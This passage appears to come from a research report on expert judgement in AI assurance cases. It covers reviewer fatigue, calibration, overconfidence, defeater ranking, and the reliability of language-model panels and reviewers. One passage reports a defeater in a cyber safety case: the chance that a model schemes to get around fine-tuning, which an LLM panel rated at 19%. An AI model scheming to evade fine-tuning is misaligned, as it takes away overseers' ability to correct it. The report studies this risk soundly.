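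### Fatigue, dropouts and fewer calibration questions

Experts may also become less careful as a session goes on. In the Australian defence study, Hemming and colleagues chose the number of questions partly to avoid fatigue, but they did not test how many questions experts could answer before tiring. They scattered most of the calibration questions among the real ones, which would let an analyst compare answers from early and late in a session. This comparison would work better for the workshops than for the first round, when the experts had two and a half weeks and could take breaks.

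Guidance on software inspection suggests much shorter sessions than the two-day workshops of the defence study. NASA recommended meetings of under two hours, and Conley reads the code-review data as showing that reviewers find fewer defects after about an hour. The NASA records do not clearly support the two-hour limit, because teams in longer meetings found more than three times as many defects. However, the longer meetings may have covered longer or worse documents, and some were probably several shorter meetings recorded as one. Teams in shorter meetings found more defects per hour of work, which could be because people tire or because they find the obvious defects first.

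People who tire of a long survey may start giving every question the same answer, and a tired expert could similarly give 0.9 to one claim after another. An analyst can look for runs of identical answers, but a run may also be correct if the evidence for each claim is equally good. If each expert gets the questions in a different random order, the analyst can see whether the runs appear late in the session or on particular questions, whatever their position.

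A heavy workload can also shrink the panel. In the defence study, 23 of the 113 people invited agreed to take part, and three withdrew before the second round because of urgent work on other projects. Losing experts does not always change the result. When Hemming and colleagues left out the 11 experts who had seen or known calibration answers, the equally weighted answers to the real questions barely changed. The nine who remained still covered a range of technical specialisms, but they were all men.

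A small assurance panel may not have that overlap. Suppose five experts give the sign claim a probability of 0.9 and the only camera engineer gives it 0.4, because the lens heater fails in freezing fog. The average is about 0.82. If the engineer is too busy for the second round and the analyst leaves out the engineer's first answer, the average rises to 0.9, and perhaps nobody will mention the heater again. The organisers should therefore keep the reasons given by anyone who drops out and share them with the rest of the panel.

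To save time, the organisers might cut the calibration questions, since these add nothing directly to the assurance case. This makes bad judgement harder to detect, though it does not make the experts' judgements worse. Suppose an expert's 90% intervals contain the true answer only 70% of the time. The table shows how often such an expert would still capture at least 80% of the true answers and so appear fairly well calibrated.

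| Calibration questions | Chance that the overconfident expert captures at least 80% of the answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 24% |

Hemming and colleagues started with ten calibration questions, which were enough to calculate weights for the experts but gave little statistical power to test whether those weights performed better than equal ones. This was one reason they added five more. With only five calibration questions, an organiser might do better to weight the experts equally, because the scores depend so heavily on luck.

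### More information can add confidence without accuracy

Giving experts more time and more evidence may not solve these problems, because several studies have found that extra information can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk by Slovic, described research on how information overload affects expert horse-race handicappers, who predict race results from data on the horses.

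Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 items of information he most wanted to have about each horse. The researchers then gave him data from 40 past races without identifying the horses. He predicted each race four times, with more items each time, and stated his confidence in each prediction. Collins gives the results in *Additional information*. With five items, the handicappers expected to be right 19% of the time, close to their actual accuracy. With ten items, they were right 17% of the time but expected 24%. With 40, they were still right 17% of the time but expected more than 30%.

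Collins also describes a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which psychologists received more and more information about a clinical case. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising. In another experiment, on predicting basketball results, extra information made people less accurate. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three further studies in which confidence again rose more than accuracy. The paper suggests that people do not allow for their limited ability to use the additional information.

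This pattern is a risk for an assurance panel, but the handicappers' task differed from a review in two ways. They had already chosen the five items they judged most useful, so the items they received later were less useful in their own judgement. In an assurance case, the most important document may be the last one an expert opens, such as a log of failed test runs that the developer left out of the report. Chance also strongly affects a race, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. But the classifier's failure rate is a fact about the system in stated conditions, and good evidence can come close to establishing it.

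The comparison fits repetitive evidence best. Suppose an expert has 90% confidence in the sign claim, and the car maker adds another test on the same photographs. The expert thinks the classifier would pass with probability 0.99 if the claim were true and 0.97 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the expert's confidence only to 90.2%. Ten such passes would raise it to about 92%, even if the expert treated each as separate evidence. An expert whose confidence rises to 97% after reading all ten reports is probably responding to the number of reports rather than their content.

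An evidence pack should therefore leave out repetition but keep anything that could show the claim to be false, even if that takes many pages. The organisers could put the main documents first and ask the experts for a probability before and after they read the rest. If their confidence has gone up, the facilitator can ask which document changed their minds, and how likely they would have been to see it if the claim were false. If they cannot answer, the extra reading may have made them more confident without making their judgements more accurate.

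### Testing whether a reviewer understands the case

The time an expert spends on a case does not show how much of it the expert has understood. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) proposed assessing the understanding of the person who decides whether to deploy a system. They argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system. That is less certain now, because decisions are made faster and with less scrutiny, and because AI tools can produce documents that look coherent but that no one really understands.

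Under the proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which is a small assurance case. Its top claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. Four sub-claims cover what the person must understand: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the decision is framed that way. For each, the person must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They must also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

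Applied to the sign classifier, such a test might include these invented questions:

- Explain: why did the testers need 2,995 signs rather than 1,000?
- Predict: if dense fog surrounds 3% of signs instead of 2%, does the classifier still meet its limit?
- Challenge: how could the classifier pass this test and still misread too many signs on the road?
- Revise: how would your confidence change if you learned that the testers had rechecked only the labels that the classifier disagreed with?

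An expert who had read only the summary would struggle with most of these questions, so asking them could reveal skimming before the expert gives any probabilities. But an expert could answer them all well and still be overconfident.

Barrett and colleagues tried the proposal on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book about extreme risks from AI. They wrote tests for both, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. Preparing and taking the tests would also add to the workload.

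### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given experts different workloads on the same assurance case and compared the quality of their judgements. The closest experiments were on other questions. Cyra and Górski (2008), in *Expert Assessment of Arguments*, tested a method for assessing arguments. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation affects the structure of the safety arguments people write. Evidence from software inspection and horse racing makes it plausible that a heavy workload harms judgement, but it can't show how large the harm would be in a robustness review.

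A direct experiment would need assurance cases for which the organisers know the right answers. To find out which claims are true, they could train several real classifiers and measure the failure rate of each on a very large set of images that the experts never see. They would then write an evidence pack for each classifier and plant flaws in some of the items, such as a wrong version number, test images that also appear in the training set, or weaker fog than the claim states. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts defeaters from six published or newly written safety arguments into seven categories, could help them choose realistic flaws.

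The organisers need to know both which items are flawed and which claims are true, because a classifier may meet or break its limit whether or not its test report is flawed. Some packs should contain no planted flaws, so that experts who object to everything do not score well.

The organisers would then assign experts at random to different workloads. A heavy workload can mean little time for each item or a large number of items, so the experiment should vary the two separately:

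| Time per item | 12 evidence items | 36 evidence items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 40 minutes | 8 hours | 24 hours |

If working quickly makes judgements less reliable, experts with 10 minutes per item should do worse whether they have 12 items or 36. If fatigue is the cause, experts with 36 items should do worse, particularly on later items. Each expert would see the items in a different random order so that the organisers could separate the effect of an item's position from its difficulty.

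The main results would be the share of planted flaws that each expert finds, the number of false alarms, and how well the expert's probabilities match the truth of the claims. The organisers could also measure how much experts with the same pack agree, and check each expert's consistency by asking them to judge a few items again a month later.

The required number of experts depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. Suppose that experts with 40 minutes per item find 55% of the flaws on average and those with 10 minutes find 40%, and that the standard deviation between experts is 20 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs

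2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.15² ≈ 28 experts at each speed

That is 56 experts, or 14 in each of the four groups. They would spend 14 × (2 + 6 + 8 + 24) = 560 hours on the evidence, not counting the time to prepare the packs. A panel of six would spend 792 hours on the 132 evidence items of one average case, at an hour each. Recruitment might be harder, because at the defence study's acceptance rate of about one in five, the organisers would have to invite roughly 275 suitable specialists.

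Calibration would be harder to measure than the share of flaws found, because the experts would judge some of the same claims, so their errors would not be independent. The organisers would need many different classifiers, and even then they could not tell whether experts who are 99.9% confident are right 99.9% of the time. Experts who know they are in an experiment may also search harder for flaws than they would in an ordinary review.

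Panels on real cases could collect part of this evidence now. If organisers randomised the order of the questions, recorded the time spent on each one and asked each expert to answer two or three of them twice, they could measure how agreement and consistency change with speed and over the course of a session. To measure the effect on accuracy, they would also need to insert known flaws or add questions whose answers they already know.

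## Can the workload be cut without weakening the judgements?

An organiser who cannot pay for 810 hours of expert time can ask about fewer claims, divide the claims among the experts, reuse earlier arguments or give part of the work to software. Each expert spends 132 of their 135 hours on the evidence, so speeding up only the work on the argument will save little time.

### Choosing which claims to elicit

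Some claims deserve less of the panel's time because a wrong answer would barely change the result. The analyst can find them with a simple sensitivity analysis, which starts with a quick estimate of every claim and its lowest and highest plausible values. The analyst then varies one estimate at a time across its range while holding the others at their best values.

The table applies it to the traffic-sign case. It uses the earlier best estimates and the product rule, which gave 0.77 for the top claim. The ranges are invented.

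| Claim | Best estimate | Plausible range | Resulting confidence in the top claim | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier meets the limit on the verification images | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.03 |
| The verification images are sufficient | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.97 | 0.51 to 0.83 | 0.32 |
| The testers worked independently | 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.03 |
| The test platform represents the car's | 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.64 to 0.79 | 0.15 |
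| Side-claim: these four are enough | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.11 |

The panel should spend its time on the images, the platform and the side-claim, and rely on its quick estimates for the other two claims. If both were at the bottom of their ranges, the result would fall only from 0.77 to 0.73. With six experts each spending an hour per claim, this would save 12 of 30 hours.

The calculation can also show that a full elicitation is not yet worth doing. Even with every claim at its highest plausible value, the product is only 0.90. If the car maker needs 0.95, it should improve the evidence before paying a panel to judge it.

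The ranges are the weak point, because they come from quick estimates and experts often make their ranges too narrow, as they did in the Australian defence study. An expert may also feel sure that the testers were independent only because nobody has checked the access records yet. To test the ranges, the panel could pick one skipped claim at random, examine it in full and see whether the answer falls within its range. Varying one estimate at a time also misses causes that several claims share. Nobody appears to have compared this kind of shortened elicitation with a full one on the same assurance case.

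### Deciding which defeaters to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues propose an order for investigating defeaters:

1. Start with defeaters that challenge a reasoning step, because they could make the argument unsound.
2. Next, take those that would force the developer to restructure the argument or change much of the system, because such changes could make finished work useless.
3. Give each remaining defeater a score and start with the highest.

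The score is

(*W*ₚ × probability + *W*ᵢ × impact) / (*W*ₑ × effort)

The probability is the chance that investigators will sustain the defeater, that is, find it correct. The impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if they refuted it. The effort is the team's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how hard the defeater is to resolve. The team sets the three weights in advance.

Barrett and colleagues apply this to two defeaters in their cyberattack example, using hypothetical values and weights of 1.

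| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| People under pressure to keep a system online have ignored the shutdown protocol | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The impact hardly affects these scores, because it is about a tenth of the probability or less. Barrett and colleagues notice this and advise teams to try different weights, but the problem comes partly from adding probability and impact. Suppose reviewers of the sign case have two defeaters that take equal effort. There is a 50% chance that the access log has gaps, but refuting this would raise confidence by only 0.01. There is a 10% chance that the test images lack dense fog, and refuting this would raise confidence by 0.09. With weights of 1, the sums are 0.51 and 0.19, so the log comes first. Multiplying instead gives 0.005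 and 0.009, which puts the fog first. Measuring how far confidence would fall if the defeater were sustained might be better still, since reviewers mostly worry about this.

Ranking defeaters saves time only if one investigated early stops the review. Suppose one of ten defeaters is fatal and each takes a day to investigate. The team finds the fatal one after 5.5 days on average in random order, and after one day with a perfect ranking. If none is fatal, the team still needs all ten days, because Assurance 2.0 requires it to deal with every defeater. The ranking adds little error in that case, since the team skips nothing. The method treats defeaters as independent, although a single new test might settle two of them. Barrett and colleagues have not tried it on a real case.

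### Dividing the evidence among specialists

If two specialists read each evidence item and all six experts judge the argument, the panel needs 2 × 132 + 6 × 3 = 282 hours instead of about 810. The average of two independent answers has about 1.7 times the random error of the average of six. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than this, because a camera engineer's opinion on fog is more reliable than a statistician's.

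The larger risk is that nobody sees how the findings fit together. Suppose the camera engineer finds small differences between artificial and real fog and considers them harmless. The machine learning engineer finds that the developers trained the network with the same fog software, and accepts this because the fog looks realistic. Together, these findings mean the network may have learned to read signs in the software's fog but not in real fog.

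Terms can also change meaning between parts of a case. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of defeaters includes an example in which "uplift", the help an AI system gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. In the sign case, "dense fog" might mean visibility below 50 metres in the claim and below 200 metres in the test plan, and a specialist who reads only the test plan would not notice the difference.

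The lead reviewer could therefore read everything. If the items are divided equally, each expert reads 44, so the lead reviewer would read another 88. That brings the total to 370 hours, still less than half of 810. The whole panel should also discuss the side-claims, since these are about whether the separate findings are enough.

### Templates and default settings

Reviewers who already know an argument template can concentrate on whether it fits the system. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes a research tool that extends this approach. The tool builds the argument from a top claim, a description of the system, the evidence, possible defeaters and a set of "theories", which are reusable rules for breaking down claims. Reviewers then check whether each theory is valid and relevant, and whether they can trust the tool. Bloomfield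 expects the benefit to grow with the size of the case, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. He also warns that theories can be hard to understand.

The tool also needs claims in a formal language. In a trial, Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 real claims into simple logical statements and back into English. The model preserved the meaning of 249 claims but altered or lost it in the other 36 (13%). For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Losing the word "dense" before "fog" could change what a robustness claim covers. Some errors may not show up in the translation back. If a claim has no verb, the model may supply "is adequate" where the author meant "is performed", and then repeat the mistake in the English version.

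A fault in a template would also appear in every case built from it. If the template has no sub-claim about labels, reviewers who trust it may never ask who checked the labels.

Default settings in assessment tools save even less time. In Diemert and Weber's model, they save about 4 hours on a Bayesian network, out of a total of 139 hours if each evidence item takes an hour.

A default can also give the wrong answer. According to Barrett and colleagues, Clarissa, a software tool for Assurance 2.0, has a plug-in that calculates confidence by adding up the doubts. If either of two tests would be enough to support a claim, the plug-in still treats both as necessary and so gives too low a figure. Users can correct the result by hand, but only if they notice the problem. Certus, Diemert's method, offers several families of ready-made rules for different kinds of argument. In his examples, about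 one step in five needed a custom rule, so an assessor who always accepted a ready-made one might misrepresent about that share of steps.

### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues replaced the human experts in a Delphi process with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. A high randomness setting made the answers vary. In each round, every instance gave a probability and then received a summary of the group's answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the probabilities fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final answer was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed little between rounds.

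The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The questions dated from after 1 December 2023, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus community, even though the community often made its forecasts months later and with newer information. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities. It was more likely to be wrong when its instances disagreed more, but this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

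The paper graphs the calibration result but gives no overall figure for accuracy. Good calibration alone would not make the panel useful, because a forecaster can achieve it by giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happen on average.

The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in a cyber safety case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the process ten times, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, but there were no outcomes to check their accuracy against.

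Newer models than GPT-4o-mini have done better in some respects. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models had overtaken a human crowd but not a group of expert forecasters. The models were typically overconfident when they gave an event a high probability. GPT-4.1 was almost perfectly calibrated for probabilities up to about 70%, but its accuracy dropped sharply above that. This is a serious weakness for assurance, where most of the probabilities that matter are above 90%.

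Other researchers have compared simulated experts with human ones on cyber risk. For a model of ransomware attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. However, the human estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the attackers' AI could do, while the simulated estimates did not always do so. In a related paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), simulated estimates aligned closely with those of only one of two groups of human experts.

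In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the most favourable later test, language model panels were accurate and calibrated on questions with checkable answers, and their estimates responded to the information they received. But the final spread of answers understated the uncertainty, partly because feedback between rounds narrowed the spread. Disagreement in the first round, or between different models, was a better warning sign. More rounds may not help much, since *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that discussion had no consistent effect on models' calibration.

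*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling were divided about simulated experts. Some worried about the lack of evidence that the approach is valid, but interest in testing it was strong because human experts are scarce and expensive. One fairly safe use is to try out draft questions. In *Scalable Delphi*, clarifying a question about ransoms resolved a discrepancy. An organiser could use simulated experts to find such ambiguities before the human panel sees the questions.

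### Do copies of one model count as independent experts?

Fifty copies of one model have the same training data and largely the same blind spots. Giving them different roles changes the emphasis of their answers but adds no knowledge. The earlier formula for repeated images of one sign can also estimate how many independent judges a group with correlated errors is equivalent to. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of language models and prompts that checked product labels for online shops. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family. At that level, 50 judges would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding thousands more would hardly change the figure. The errors of copies of a single model might be even more strongly correlated.

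Using models from different companies helps, but only to a degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated that 32 judges were worth about two independent votes on three language tasks.

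A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Combining models can still help, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel did better than each of its members.

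Most of these tasks involved choosing a label or an answer, so the exact figures may not apply to probabilities for a robustness claim, though the general problem probably does. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares using a team of identical models to asking one person for the same estimate repeatedly, which helps less than asking different people.

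An analyst should therefore count a panel of copies of one model as a single expert. Suppose four human experts each give the sign claim a probability of 0.5 and 50 copies of a model each give it 0.9. The average is 0.87 if every copy is counted separately and 0.58 if the copies are counted as one expert.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can also read the case and point out problems. *LLMs as Judges* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published assurance cases, including one for a drug pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of four review criteria and three kinds of prompt, which produced 960 reviews in total.

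One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. There was no list of known flaws to compare the reviews with. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example. Its reviews were most useful for checking the structure of the argument, where they scored 1.9. They scored about 3 on the other criteria, such as whether the argument was convincing.

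DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that nothing in the pump's assurance case supported the claim that the pump avoids giving too much of the drug. Gemini flagged the claim that the pump avoids giving too little as unsupported, although the case did contain evidence for it. Every model missed some unsupported claims. When the models rated the quality of the cases, their agreement was close to chance, with kappa between −0.16 and 0.15.

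These cases were also small, with at most 76 elements, and the models received only the text of the argument. They sometimes treated supporting documents as a problem only because the documents had not been provided. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model could check a test report, the task that takes up most of the hours.

Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, automated one part of that work by training a small language model to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The product being assessed was a wildfire monitor that has to comply with the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The training data came from assurance cases that another model had generated from the manufacturer's documents. The trained model was correct on 21 of 24 test pairs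 (88%) from an independent auditor's records. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%.

The product's owner, who was also a co-author, then checked 60 predictions from four versions of the evaluator. The owner agreed with only 41.7% of those from the version that had scored 88%, although some of the rest may have been marked "unsure". The 41.7% probably represents 5 of 12 predictions, so it is also very imprecise. A language model meant as an independent check agreed with 25%. The gap between 88% and 41.7% shows why an organiser should not rely on a single accuracy figure from a small test.

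The evaluator also checks only whether the text of the evidence supports the claim, not whether the evidence is true. It might accept a report on the sign classifier even if the testers had used last year's camera. The document search behind it may be more useful for now. Of the 356 evidence entries in the generated cases, 49 had no link to a document, and a developer could fix such gaps before the experts start work.

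### Speed and the reviewer's own understanding

A tool could save experts a great deal of time by choosing what they read. Suppose again that 5 of the 132 evidence items have serious flaws, and that a tool flags each flawed item with probability 0.8 and each sound one with probability 0.2. An expert who reads only the flagged items reads about 29 and saves about 103 hours. If the tool's mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags all five flawed items is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 29 items chosen at random, the chance would be below 1 in 1,000. The tool would still leave at least one serious flaw unread about two times in three, and an expert who trusts it may not lower their confidence to allow for unread flaws. *LLMs as Judges* names over-reliance of this kind as a risk, but does not measure it.

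Bloomfield's main concern is that automation may remove work that people learn from. He distinguishes struggle that produces understanding, and so leads to a good case, from struggle that only adds work. Copying version numbers into a table mostly adds work, while working out how a classifier could pass its test and still fail in fog teaches the reviewer about the system. He thinks a developer who sees a safety case only as a document will automate different things from one who sees it as a way to understand the system.

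The two kinds of struggle can be hard to tell apart in advance. Bloomfield notes that even editorial problems can lead to sudden insights. For example, a reviewer who finds two different camera names while tidying a table may have discovered that the testers used the wrong camera.

He also tried using ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters in a project report. They raised many of the same core risks, but each found some that the other missed, and discussing the problem with them helped to clarify it. Neither found the defeater he considered most important, though both found the general class it belonged to. He warns that long, persuasive lists can overwhelm reviewers, reduce their scrutiny and replace their own thinking. He used the overlap between the two lists to make a speculative capture-recapture estimate of about 70 defeaters in total, compared with about 40 listed. If both models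 tend to find the same obvious problems, the true number is higher.

This evidence consists of one expert's argument and a few small trials, and it doesn't measure how much understanding reviewers lose. But it suggests an easy precaution, which is for experts to write down their own defeaters and first probabilities before they see the tool's output. The organisers can also add a few evidence items with known flaws that the tool has missed. If experts who use the tool miss these flaws more often than experts who don't, the tool is weakening their judgement, even if it saves time.
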